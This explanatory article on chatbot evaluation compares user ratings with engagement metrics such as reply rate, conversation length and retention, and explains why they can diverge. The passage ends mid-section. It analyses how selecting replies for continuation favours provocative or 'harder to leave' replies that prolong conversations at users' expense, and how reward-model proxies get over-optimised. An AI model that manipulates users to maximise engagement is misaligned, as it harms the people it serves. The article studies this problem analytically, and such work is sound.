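# User ratings and engagement metrics for open-domain chatbots, and why they can disagree

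## What is measured when people talk with a chatbot

An open-domain dialogue system is a chatbot meant to converse on any subject, without a fixed task to complete. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai are open-domain systems, and people also use general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini this way much of the time. To learn whether a conversation went well, developers can ask the user for a rating or measure what the user does, such as whether they reply, how long they keep talking and whether they return the next week. These measures of behaviour are called engagement metrics. It matters that ratings and engagement metrics can disagree, because developers use both to choose between versions of a chatbot and to train new ones.

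### The missing success test

Anyone can check whether a flight-booking system did its job. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a set of customer-service tests for language models, has a model talk with a simulated customer and then compares the final state of the database with the state that correct handling would have left. The model scores 1 if the two match exactly and its messages contained what the customer needed to know, such as the amount of a refund, and 0 otherwise. The check misses some violations (a model that issues a refund without asking the customer to confirm breaks the rules and can still pass), but it gives evaluators a measure of success that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

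A casual conversation, such as a chat about a sister's wedding, leaves no database to check for whether it succeeded. *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues, 2018) describes this difficulty in explaining how to score the Alexa Prize, Amazon's university competition for conversational bots. Many products handle both tasks with a checkable result and conversations without one. The same assistant may write code for a user and then listen to them complain about work, and testing whether the code runs measures only the first.

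Dialogue researchers wanted the user's opinion even when they had a success test. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, combined the two for spoken systems such as a train-timetable service. An answer key lists what the caller and the system must convey to each other: the two cities, the part of the day, the departure time. Task success is then κ = (P(A) − P(E)) / (1 − P(E)), where P(A) is the share of items that match the key and P(E) the share that would match by luck. Overall performance is

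performance = α·N(κ) − Σ wᵢ·N(cᵢ)

Here the cᵢ are costs, such as the number of utterances or the time taken, and N puts all the measures on a common scale. The weights α and wᵢ come from a regression that predicts users' satisfaction ratings. In the invented data that illustrate the method, one agent completes its tasks better than the other (a mean κ of 0.83 against 0.66) but satisfies users less (2 against 3.5, on ratings that run up to 6). Its ratings are lower because callers spend so much of the dialogue correcting it.

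PARADISE lowers a system's score for long dialogues. Researchers applied the framework to working systems for email, voice dialling and train times (*Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*, 2019), and for such systems the penalty makes sense. For social chatbots, developers instead treated longer conversations as better. Microsoft launched XiaoIce, a companion chatbot, in China in 2014, and Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measured its success by the average number of turns per session in *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*. Large language models have since made fluent conversation easy to produce. In *CharacterFlywheel*, an account of Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) name Character.ai, Chai, Talkie.ai and Replika as products that attract millions of users. They add that social chat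 has ambiguous goals and lacks the verifiable rewards that help developers train models for mathematics or code.

### One conversation and its numbers

Ana, a hypothetical user, opens a chatbot app one Monday evening. She complains about her sister's wedding plans, asks for an excuse to skip the rehearsal, tells a long story about another wedding, and says goodnight. The log records six exchanges, each consisting of a user message and the chatbot's reply.

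| Exchange | Ana's message sent at | Words in it | What Ana did after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:00 | 6 | answered |
| 2 | 20:01 | 24 | answered |
| 3 | 20:03 | 11 | asked for a new version, then answered that |
| 4 | 20:05 | 38 | gave a thumbs-up, answered seven minutes later |
| 5 | 20:12 | 9 | answered |
| 6 | 20:14 | 3 | gave the conversation four stars out of five and left |

Evaluators can draw many numbers from a log like this. It helps to sort them by whether they apply to a turn, a conversation or a user, and by where they come from. Users provide some when asked, the system records some, and a program computes some from the text.

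| Level | Asked | Observed | Computed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | thumbs or stars for one reply | reply rate, retry rate, user message length | predicted chance that the user answers |
| Conversation | stars at the end | length, duration | average of a program's scores for each reply |
| User | survey on the wish to use the chatbot again | active days, retention | (seldom used) |

**Ratings.** The meaning of a star rating depends on the question users are asked. The Alexa Prize asked users how they felt, on a scale of one to five, "about speaking with this socialbot again", which is closer to a forecast of behaviour than to a judgment of quality. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), a paper from the companion-app company Chai, describes star ratings for single replies. The app asks users to rate about 5% of replies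 on a scale of one to four, and the S-star rate is the share of rated replies with at least S stars. A thumbs-up rate depends on whether the denominator is rated replies or all replies. Ana's single thumbs-up is 100% of the thumbs she gave and 17% of the replies she received.

**Reply rate** is the share of chatbot replies that the user answers. Ana's is 5/6, or 0.83. Meta's version counts an answer only if it comes within ten minutes, so Ana's answer after a seven-minute pause still counts. Chai also tried a stricter label, which counts a reply as engaging only if the user sends at least K more messages after it. With K = 2, the chatbot's last two replies to Ana fail and the other four pass.

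**Retry rate** is the share of replies that the user asks the system to regenerate at least once. Ana's is 1/6. Irvine and colleagues treat a retry as a sign of dissatisfaction, but someone who enjoys the game may also retry just to see another reply.

**User message length** is the mean or median number of words or characters per message. Ana's mean is 15 words and her median 10, because one long story raises the mean. Walker, Harmon and colleagues (2021) used the median in *Modeling Performance in Open-Domain Dialogue with PARADISE* and expected longer messages to mean greater engagement. But people who send more messages may write shorter ones. In *GenAI-DBT* (2026), a pilot trial of chatbots for mindfulness training, participants in one group sent an average of 118 messages each and those in another sent 46, but the first group typed only a fifth more characters in total. Its messages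 were about half as long, so the first group appears more engaged by message count but less engaged by message length.

**Conversation length** is the number of exchanges in a conversation, and the mean is the total number of exchanges divided by the number of conversations. Counts reported in "turns" can be misread because the word has two meanings. A turn is ordinarily one message by one party, so Ana's conversation has twelve, but Walker, Harmon and colleagues note that in the Alexa Prize a "turn" meant a user message and a system message together, which gives six. Researchers also choose where one conversation ends and the next begins. *When LLMs Can't Help* (2025), a study of a nutrition chatbot, grouped messages into one conversation when they came within five minutes of each other. Under that rule, Ana's pause splits her evening into conversations of four exchanges and two, and her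 mean length drops from six to three.

**Duration** is less reliable, since people leave apps open. Suppose Ana starts chatting at 20:00, puts down her phone at 20:14 and closes the app at 23:30, for a raw session of 210 minutes. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (2026), a study of the mental-health chatbot Ash, capped sessions at 120 minutes, so it would record hers as 120. *GenAI-DBT* left out pauses of more than 120 minutes, so it would record 14.

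**Retention** on day X is the number of new users who are active X days after their first conversation, divided by the number of new users. Chai tracks day 30. Irvine and colleagues call the measure expensive, because the same users must stay on the same chatbot for the whole period. It also counts each person as either retained or not, however often they return. *Sports Agent* (2026), which describes a chatbot for sports statistics, defines seven-day retention as a return exactly seven days after the first active date. Under that definition, a user who comes back on days 2, 6, 8 and 30 is not retained at day 7, even though she is retained at day 30.

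Counts of active days are less strict. *IceBreaker for Conversational Agents* (2026) uses the number of days active within a seven-day window, which is three for Ana's first week. Nie and colleagues split engagement into breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of periods in the test week, such as days, in which a user was active (3/7 for Ana). Depth is the average amount of engagement among users who were active at all, so it can fall when more people become active. Say 50 of 100 users each send 20 messages in a week, which makes depth 20. If a new version keeps all of them and draws in ten more people who send two messages each, breadth and the total number of messages rise, but depth falls to 17.

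### From single replies to whole conversations

Reply rate and mean conversation length look like separate measures, but they carry the same information. Every conversation contains exactly one reply that nobody answers, the last. Across any set of conversations, then, the unanswered share of replies equals the number of conversations divided by the number of exchanges, and so

mean length = 1 / (1 − reply rate)

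For Ana that is 1 / (1 − 5/6) = 6. This is arithmetic and requires no assumptions about how users behave, provided that both measures use the same rule for when a conversation ends.

Predicting what a better chatbot would achieve does need an assumption. The simplest is that after each exchange the user continues with a constant probability p. The first exchange always happens, the second happens with probability p, the third with probability p², and the expected length is

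1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1 / (1 − p)

If p is the probability that a user continues after each reply, the average conversation lasts 10 exchanges at p = 0.90 and 12.5 at p = 0.92. Conversations become 25% longer, though few users would notice the two-point difference in any single message. The effect is this large only when p is already high. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.52 lengthens the average from 2 exchanges to 2.08. The effect also depends on improving every reply. Improving one reply by two points, when p is otherwise 0.90, adds 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 of an exchange.

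The assumption of a constant p fits better than one might expect, though p cannot be strictly constant because users differ from one another and get tired. Walker, Harmon and colleagues studied about 32,000 conversations with Athena, an Alexa Prize bot. Many ended after a single exchange, apparently because someone had started the bot by accident. Those that reached five had a mean length of 23.7 exchanges and a median of 17, and 3% ran past 75. A constant p of about 0.95 from the fifth exchange on reproduces that mean and implies a median of 18, with 2.5% running past 75.

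In *Predictive Engagement*, Ghazarian, Weischedel and colleagues (2020) asked recruited workers to score 297 replies from 50 conversations for how engaging they were. The average of a conversation's reply scores correlated at 0.85 with the score that participants had given the whole conversation, while the score of its worst reply correlated at only 0.49. One very bad reply lowers the average a little, but in behavioural data it may be the reply at which the user leaves, in which case there are no later replies to average.

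### Engagingness and engagement

The workers who scored those 297 replies were giving opinions about text, whereas Ana's answer at 20:12 is behaviour. Papers use "engagement" for both, and readers who miss the difference will see contradictions where there are none. Below, "engagingness" means a judge's or a model's rating of how engaging a response is, and "engagement" means measured behaviour.

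See, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *What makes a good conversation?*, report engagingness scores for a chat task that ConvAI2, a research competition, had scored with the question "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" Participants were told to chat for six to eight turns, so conversation length could hardly have served as a measure. Venkatesh and colleagues, whose users could stop whenever they liked, took the number of turns and the total duration as signs of engagement. They recognised that a conversation may also run long because the bot keeps misunderstanding, but concluded from a random sample that this was rare. They also recruited more than 2,000 users to rate their conversations for engagement, so even within their paper "engagement" refers to both behaviour and opinion.

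Some measures fall between user ratings and engagement metrics. In *Towards Coherent and Engaging Spoken Dialog Response Generation Using Automatic Conversation Evaluators* (2019), annotators read other people's chats and marked yes or no beside the statement "I want to continue the conversation", so they were judging whether they would continue a chat they had not taken part in. *EnDex* (2022) instead starts from behaviour, training a program on human reactions to social-media posts to score how engaging a piece of dialogue is. The cleanest approach is to collect opinions and behaviour from the same people. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,400 participants in six countries. They asked whether participants would want to use the chatbot again, and took the number and length of messages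 from the logs.

### Reward models, best-of-N selection and A/B tests

A developer who has chosen a measure can build a chatbot to raise it. The usual first step is to train a reward model, a program that takes the conversation so far and a possible reply and predicts how well that reply will do on the measure. The training examples may come from judges who compared two replies, in which case the model learns to give the preferred reply a higher score. They may also come from users' behaviour. Chai labelled millions of logged replies by whether the user answered, and trained a model to predict the probability of an answer. Meta combined both kinds of data, but relied mainly on judges' preferences because Nie and colleagues found the behavioural data noisy.

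Best-of-N selection is the simplest use of a reward model. Suppose the chatbot drafts four replies to Ana's wedding story and the reward model gives them 0.81, 0.90, 0.77 and 0.86. The system sends only the second. This doesn't change the chatbot, and each message takes four times as much computation to generate. Developers can also train the chatbot on the selected replies, or use the reward model's score directly in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring replies more likely.

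An A/B test measures whether users then behave differently. The company assigns users at random to the old version or the new one and compares the averages. Meta typically gives each version 10% of traffic for a week and reports the lift, 100 × (new average / old average − 1). Random assignment matters because usage also changes for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. *Sports Agent* compared its old system in July 2026 with its new one in October and found that seven-day retention was 2.39 times as high with the new one. The sports calendar differs between those months, and the users may too, so the comparison cannot show how much of the rise came from the new system.

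## Why ratings and engagement can diverge in theory

Ratings and engagement metrics can move in opposite directions even when developers collect both correctly. People may keep talking for reasons other than enjoyment, and the few who leave ratings may not be typical users. A correlation between ratings and engagement across chatbots can also reverse within each chatbot, and choosing replies by one measure can remove its correlation with the other. The numbers in the worked examples below are invented.

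### Why people keep talking

Each message a user sends adds one exchange to the conversation, whatever the reason for sending it. The user may have enjoyed the last reply, found it annoying enough to argue with, failed to understand it, or been putting off going to bed. Only enjoyment gives much reason to expect a high rating.

Coding assistants provide the clearest evidence that people continue conversations because something went wrong, though their users have tasks to finish, which users of open-domain chatbots may not. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, used a language model to score the sentiment of messages that 372 Google developers sent to an internal assistant. Conversations with negative sentiment lasted about 10 turns, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) also reports that satisfaction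 falls as conversations lengthen, typically because the first answer didn't give the user what they needed.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models people who keep using a platform against their own wishes. The authors had feeds of posts and videos in mind, and they assumed a platform that aims to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay. Each user has two selves, an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". When the model is applied to a chatbot, the unit is one exchange.

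For each exchange, the user gives up W, the value of whatever else she could be doing. While the reflective self is interested, an exchange is worth v to it on average. After each exchange it stays interested with probability q, and once it loses interest, further exchanges are worth nothing to it. The impulsive self reacts first. With probability p the latest exchange appeals to it, and the user continues without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. Kleinberg and colleagues call q the "span" of the content and p its "moreishness", the quality that makes someone reach for another potato chip.

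A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as the reflective self is interested, on average 1/(1 − q) exchanges, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. The second lasts as long as the impulsive self keeps going, on average p/(1 − p) exchanges, and each costs W. Adding the phases gives

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it correctly anticipates what will happen. If the expected benefit is negative, the user stays away and both quantities are zero. With W = 1, four versions of a chatbot might compare like this:

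| Version | v | q | p | Exchanges | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.80 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Harder to leave | 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Slower to get to the point | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 3 |

A developer who sees only conversation length cannot tell the second version from the third. The fourth does worse than the original, although its users never act on impulse, because it spreads its value over too many exchanges. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging content differs from the most beneficial, the most engaging content has either a higher p or both a higher q and a lower v. Their example of a higher q with a lower v is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chatbot that needs several attempts to understand a question is a similar case.

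If the developer keeps raising p in the third version, conversations get longer until p reaches 0.83, where they average 10 exchanges and the benefit is zero. Above 0.83 the user quits altogether, so engagement in the usage data would rise steadily and then collapse.

Moreishness isn't always bad, because people often enjoy what tempts them. Suppose that v = 2 + p, while q stays at 0.80. As p rises, the benefit grows from 5 to a peak of about 6.5, at p = 0.55 and 6.2 exchanges. Beyond that, conversations keep getting longer while the benefit falls. By p = 0.90, they last 14.5 exchanges and the benefit has fallen to zero. Engagement is therefore a good guide to benefit only up to p = 0.55.

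The model assumes that the reflective self's preferences are what the person really wants, which some people would dispute. It also draws every item independently from the same distribution. This suits a feed better than a conversation, where each reply depends on what the user has just written and a good answer may leave nothing more to ask. The model applies to ratings only if we assume that they reflect the benefit to the reflective self. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a survey after the session could give a noisy estimate of that benefit, but people can also rate on impulse. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found above-average thumbs-up rates for conversations that risked distorting users' beliefs or decisions, so a high rating may not mean that a conversation served the user well.

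Developers could look for moreishness by asking users how long they had wanted to talk. In the model, the gap between that and the actual length is p/(1 − p), or three exchanges for the version that is harder to leave. Developers could also suggest a break partway through and count how many people leave at once, or plot satisfaction against session length. As sessions get longer, satisfaction must eventually rise if q is greater than p, and fall if p is greater than q, because most of the extra exchanges then come after the user's real interest has ended.

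### Who leaves a rating

Most users never rate anything. In a study by Nam and colleagues, developers used the thumbs buttons on 0.6% of turns and in 2% of conversations. Ratings this sparse can misrepresent users as a whole if the people who rate differ from those who don't.

Suppose that 60 of 100 users would give a conversation five stars and the other 40 would give it one star. If 20% of the pleased users and 5% of the displeased users leave a rating, the developer receives twelve 5s and two 1s, for a mean of 62/14 ≈ 4.43. If everyone had left a rating, the mean would have been 3.4.

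This is non-response bias, and a larger sample doesn't remove it. With 100,000 such users, the developer would get 14,000 ratings, still with a mean of 4.43. The error depends on how much more likely one group is to rate than the other. If the two response rates were swapped, the developer would get three 5s and eight 1s, with a mean of 2.09. The developer also can't tell from the ratings alone whether they are biased. Twelve 5s and two 1s would also be expected if 86 users were pleased, 14 were displeased, and 14% of each group left a rating, in which case 4.43 would be about right.

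*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) simulated the case in which unhappy users rate more. The simulation used chatbot replies that GPT-4 had already scored, 62% of which counted as good, and simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to leave a rating after a bad reply as after a good one. Only 26% of the resulting ratings were positive. Reweighting the ratings to match each topic's share of all conversations raised the estimated share of good replies to between 36% and 38%. This correction fell short because users' opinions also affected who left ratings within each topic. The best method estimated 55%, with a 95% interval from 38% to 72%, but it required a rough estimate in advance of how much more likely unhappy users were to respond. Because the user behavior was simulated, the study shows how large the bias can become but doesn't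 measure how large it usually is.

Evidence from real users comes mostly from other products. *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews* (Askalidis and Malthouse, 2016) compared reviews at four online retailers. Customers who wrote a review unprompted gave 3.88 stars on average, while those who had received an email asking for one gave 4.3. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) found the opposite pattern among users of Yahoo's internet radio service. Ratings of 4 and 5 were many times rarer when users were asked to rate ten songs picked at random than when they chose which songs to rate. Part of the difference arose because the service played people music they were likely to enjoy. But 65% of the listeners also said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it, and they reported rating songs they loved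 or hated more often than songs they felt neutral about. A chatbot developer therefore can't assume, without checking, that voluntary ratings are higher or lower than the ratings users would give if asked.

Asking everyone for a rating helps, but the timing matters. In October 2019, the game store Steam began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared reviews written just before and just after that point. Reviews were 4.25 times as numerous just after it, and the gap in the share of positive reviews widened by 6.6 percentage points. The request reached only people who had kept playing. Similarly, a chatbot that asks for stars after the tenth exchange collects ratings only from users who stayed that long, so its ratings partly depend on engagement.

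Ratings and engagement can also diverge when the mix of users who leave ratings changes. Suppose satisfied users give a chatbot 5 and the others give it 1. A new version satisfies 70 users in 100 instead of 60 and keeps users talking for longer. It also asks everyone for a rating, and half of each group agree. The developer receives 35 fives and 15 ones, a mean of 3.8, which matches the true mean across all 100 users. The old version's true mean was 3.4, but its recorded mean was 4.43 because satisfied users were more likely to rate it. The recorded mean therefore falls while engagement rises, even though more users are satisfied.

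A developer can detect non-response bias by asking a random sample of users for ratings, getting nearly all of them to answer, and comparing the result with the voluntary ratings. If many of the sampled users ignore the question, the sample can have non-response bias too. Usage logs cover everyone, so the developer can also check whether raters have longer conversations than other users. Even if the lengths are equal, the two groups may hold different opinions.

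### Comparing chatbots and comparing conversations

Three chatbots average 8, 12 and 16 exchanges per conversation and receive average ratings of 2.6, 3.0 and 3.4. For each chatbot, every exchange beyond its average lowers the rating by 0.05. The table shows the ratings of a short, an average and a long conversation with each chatbot.

| Chatbot | 4 exchanges shorter than average | Average | 4 exchanges longer |
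|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 exchanges, 2.8 stars | 8 exchanges, 2.6 stars | 12 exchanges, 2.4 stars |
| B | 8 exchanges, 3.2 stars | 12 exchanges, 3.0 stars | 16 exchanges, 2.8 stars |
| C | 12 exchanges, 3.6 stars | 16 exchanges, 3.4 stars | 20 exchanges, 3.2 stars |

Across the three chatbots, longer average conversations go with higher average ratings, but within any one chatbot, longer conversations get lower ratings. This happens because people stay longer with a better chatbot, but any given chatbot's longest conversations include many in which the user was trying to repair a misunderstanding.

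Statisticians call such reversals Simpson's paradox. Lerman (2017), in *Computational Social Scientist Beware*, warns that data about online behaviour are prone to it because they mix groups of people who differ in size and habits. Pooling all the conversations doesn't resolve the disagreement either, because the sign of the correlation depends on how much lengths vary within each chatbot. The nine conversations in the table have a correlation of +0.32 between length and rating, but it would turn negative if lengths within each chatbot had a standard deviation above about 4.6 exchanges. Real lengths vary far more than that because a few conversations run very long.

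Ratings and engagement can be correlated across chatbots, using each chatbot's averages (the system-level correlation), or across individual conversations (the conversation-level correlation). The two correlations can differ greatly in size even when they have the same sign, because averaging reduces noise. Suppose both measures rise with a chatbot's quality, which accounts for a tenth of the variance in each, and the rest is unrelated noise. The conversation-level correlation is then 0.10. Averaging 100 conversations per chatbot divides the noise variance by 100, which raises the system-level correlation to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.009) = 0.92. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures of text quality, describes this pattern in earlier studies, where the measures agree with human judges better about systems than about single sentences.

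A single chatbot can also produce a high system-level correlation. If three chatbots average 11, 12 and 13 exchanges and get ratings of 3.2, 3.1 and 3.0, the correlation is −1. Adding a broken one that people abandon after 2 exchanges and rate 1.2 raises the correlation to +0.97. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) discusses this weakness and an alternative that avoids it, which is to check how often a measure ranks the better of two systems higher.

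Which correlation matters depends on the decision. A company choosing between chatbots needs the correlation between their average lengths and average ratings, while a company choosing which logged conversations to train on needs the correlation among each chatbot's own conversations. In the example above, training on each chatbot's longest conversations would mean training on its worst-rated ones. An analyst can check whether the two correlations differ by computing the first from the chatbots' averages, then subtracting each chatbot's mean length and mean rating from the values for its conversations and computing the second from the results. Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman (2018), in *Can you Trust the Trend?*, automated this kind of comparison and found several new reversals in data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange.

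### Selecting replies on a proxy

A chatbot has drafted two replies to Ana's request for an excuse to skip the rehearsal. Users give the polite one 4 stars on average and continue after it with probability 0.80. They give the provocative one 3 stars and continue with probability 0.86. A system that selects on continuation will send the provocative reply every time. If all replies were like this, conversations would average 7.1 exchanges instead of 5, and ratings would drop by a star. Selecting on ratings would do the reverse, and the engagement figures would make the chatbot look worse. (Experiments that train chatbots to keep people talking, covered below, measure how much provocation really achieves.)

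Checking first that continuation and ratings are correlated isn't enough to avoid this. Suppose half of the chatbot's drafts are dull, 45% are polite and 5% are provocative. The dull drafts get 2 stars and have a continuation probability of 0.60. Across all the drafts, the correlation between rating and continuation probability is 0.94. The developer then uses best-of-N selection to send the draft with the highest continuation probability.

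| Drafts per reply (N) | Chance of continuing | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 2.95 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 3.69 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 3.44 |
| 64 | 0.86 | 3.04 |

When the system picks from four drafts, it mostly replaces dull replies with polite ones, and both ratings and continuation improve. With 64 drafts, at least one is almost certain to be provocative, and the system sends that one. Continuation rises throughout, but ratings lose most of their earlier gain.

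This is a case of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's 1975 observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains several ways this happens. The table shows the "extremal" form, in which strong selection reaches replies too rare to have had much influence on the original correlation. A milder "regressional" form appears whenever the correlation is imperfect, because the draft with the best predicted score usually owes part of that score to luck and so does worse than predicted.

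In the "causal" form of Goodhart's law, the proxy and the goal are correlated only because something else raises both. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting answers by its score then produces longer answers that are no more informative. In conversation, an interesting subject may both keep people talking and earn a high rating. A chatbot that ends every reply with a question can lengthen the conversation without making the subject more interesting.

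Selecting for a proxy does more damage when large gaps between the proxy and the goal are more common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the effect is very weak if these gaps follow a normal distribution, in which extreme gaps are rare. If the gaps follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the proxy and the goal become negatively correlated among the options that score highest on the proxy. For a chatbot, the danger is occasional replies that people answer far more often than the replies' quality would predict.

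Proxies can also fail because they leave things out. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes earlier work by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved that optimising a proxy that includes only some of the relevant features can, under certain assumptions, lead to arbitrarily bad results. Whether a user replies to a chatbot may have little to do with whether its advice was sound, so selecting responses that get replies does little to protect the quality of the advice.

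Developers can detect the effects of Goodhart's law by testing several strengths of selection and, at each one, recording a measure that isn't used in the selection. In the example, a developer who compared only N = 1 with N = 4 would see ratings and continuation rise together, and might wrongly conclude that 64 drafts would be better still.

### When the measures should agree

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that engagement is a safe target if no available content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value per exchange. The most engaging version will then be close to the most beneficial one. Suppose, again with W = 1, that p is never above 0.05, v is always within 0.05 of 2, and the most beneficial version averages 5 exchanges. Choosing the most engaging version instead reduces the benefit from about 5 by at most 0.61. Ratings should favour the same version if they track that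 benefit and come from typical users.

Ratings and engagement are also likely to agree when one chatbot is plainly worse than another. A chatbot that produces nonsense will annoy its users and lose them, like the broken one in the earlier example. The two metrics are more likely to disagree once developers have fixed such faults and are choosing between competent versions.

Return visits should follow ratings more closely than conversation length does, because in the model the reflective self decides whether to open the app, while the impulsive self can only prolong a session that has already begun. *Feedback Effect in User Interaction with Intelligent Assistants* (Xiu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), a study from Apple, found that people delayed or reduced their use of an assistant after unhelpful responses. A bad answer can therefore lengthen the current conversation, as the user rephrases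 the question, but make the user less likely to come back the next day.

In practice, users' satisfaction may be only weakly linked to whether they return. Among the Google developers, the sentiment of someone's messages over four weeks had a correlation of only 0.15 with whether they used the assistant in the next four. People also come back out of habit or because they have no alternative, and a notification can draw them in before they have thought about it. Even so, a developer can interpret conversation length better by knowing how many people use the chatbot. If conversations get longer while fewer people open the app, Kleinberg and colleagues would suspect moreishness. If both numbers rise, users are more likely to be getting something they want.

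## Ratings by recruited judges and volunteer voters

Most dialogue researchers don't have a large user base whose behaviour they can log, so many pay people to rate a chatbot after chatting with it or reading someone else's chat with it. Researchers usually fix the length of these chats in advance, so the studies can show how judgments of engagingness relate to other judgments, but not whether people would have kept talking. Since 2023, volunteers on public websites have also cast millions of votes comparing two chatbots' answers to the same prompt.

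### What judges do

The simplest method is a numerical scale. Judges in the ConvAI2 competition, for example, rated their enjoyment of a chat from 1 to 4. Some judges are more generous than others, and *ACUTE-EVAL* (Li, Weston and Roller, 2019) warns that the first chatbot a judge rates also affects the scores they give to later ones. Scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare. Researchers can also ask judges to label each reply, which shows where a conversation went wrong, but a judge who sees only one reply at a time can't tell when the chatbot repeats a story.

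In ACUTE-Eval, a protocol that Li and colleagues proposed, a judge reads two whole conversations side by side, each between a person and a different chatbot, and picks the better chatbot instead of rating each one on a scale. To choose the wording of the questions, Li and colleagues tried 13 versions on conversation pairs in which a human was clearly better than a weak chatbot. When they asked which speaker was more boring, 69.6% of judges gave the same answer, compared with 86.7% when they asked judges to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and to say which was the interesting one. Only about 20 people answered each version, so the difference amounts to three or four people.

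For engagingness, the best wording was "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?", which the developers of Facebook's BlenderBot adopted in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020). Judges who answer this question have never talked to either chatbot, so they are predicting engagement.

In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) wanted more concrete questions for evaluating Google's chatbot Meena. They asked judges whether each reply made sense and, if so, whether it was specific to the conversation. "That's nice" is a sensible reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit dozens of other remarks. The sensibleness and specificity average (SSA) is the mean of the percentage of replies judged sensible and the percentage judged specific.

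To show why they asked judges about both sensibleness and specificity, Adiwardana and colleagues built a bot that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok". Judges called 70% of its replies sensible, compared with 62% for DialoGPT, a neural chatbot from Microsoft. None of the trivial bot's replies were specific, so its SSA, the average of the two percentages, was 35% against DialoGPT's 51%. In free conversation, Meena scored 79% and people scored 86%. Adiwardana and colleagues also tested XiaoIce, but cautioned that the comparison favoured Meena because XiaoIce was a product built for long-term engagement, which SSA doesn't measure.

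*Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) extended yes-or-no labels to 16 behaviours, including contradicting oneself, ignoring the user, showing empathy and getting a fact wrong. Under this protocol, called ABC-Eval, judges first practise on three conversations with known answers, then mark every reply in a real conversation for a few behaviours at a time. A developer learns that a chatbot contradicts itself in, say, 5% of its replies, which is easier to act on than a consistency score of 3.4.

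### Engaging but not human

See and colleagues used numerical scales to find out how one change to a chatbot affects several judgments. They built 28 versions of a small neural chatbot, and more than 100 crowdworkers tried each version. The crowdworkers played assigned characters, chatted for six turns to get to know their partner, and then answered eight questions, including how much they had enjoyed the conversation (engagingness) and whether they thought their partner was a bot or a human (humanness). The scores below are on a scale from 1 to 4 and are corrected for strict and lenient judges. The share of replies containing a question comes from a separate set of test dialogues.

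| Partner | Replies with a question | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chatbot | 81% | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Less repetition | 50% | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Less repetition, few questions | 2% | 2.84 | 2.46 |
| Less repetition, more questions | 66% | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Less repetition, constant questions | 99.5% | 2.74 | 2.19 |
| Human | 29% | 3.04 | 3.35 |

Reducing repetition greatly improved the scores for both engagingness and humanness. Increasing the share of questions from 50% to 66% raised engagingness by 0.17 and lowered humanness by 0.05. Each score is uncertain by about 0.1, so the gain is only suggestive and the drop could easily be chance. The comparison with people is more secure. The most engaging version scored within 0.05 of a human partner on engagingness but a full point lower on humanness, so people can evidently enjoy talking to something they recognise as a bot.

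Constantly asking questions lowered both scores, yet only 11.9% of judges complained that this version asked too many. The judges' task was to get acquainted, and See and colleagues suspect that people would be less patient with so many questions in ordinary conversation.

### Telling chatbots apart

Chatbots can get similar ratings on a scale even when people clearly prefer one in a direct comparison. See and colleagues made some versions of a chatbot use rarer words. People who chatted with these versions rated them hardly more interesting than the version with reduced repetition (3.00 and 3.06, against 2.96, before correction). When other judges compared the transcripts side by side, they picked the versions with rarer words 75.5% and 84.1% of the time. One explanation See and colleagues offer is that people who had just chatted were rating how interesting the task was, which hardly varied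 between chatbots.

Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, compared protocols more systematically. They tested the 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot against the same model without a minimum reply length, a model with only 90 million parameters, and a model trained on Reddit posts but not further trained on dialogue. The table shows how often judges preferred the first model to each of the others.

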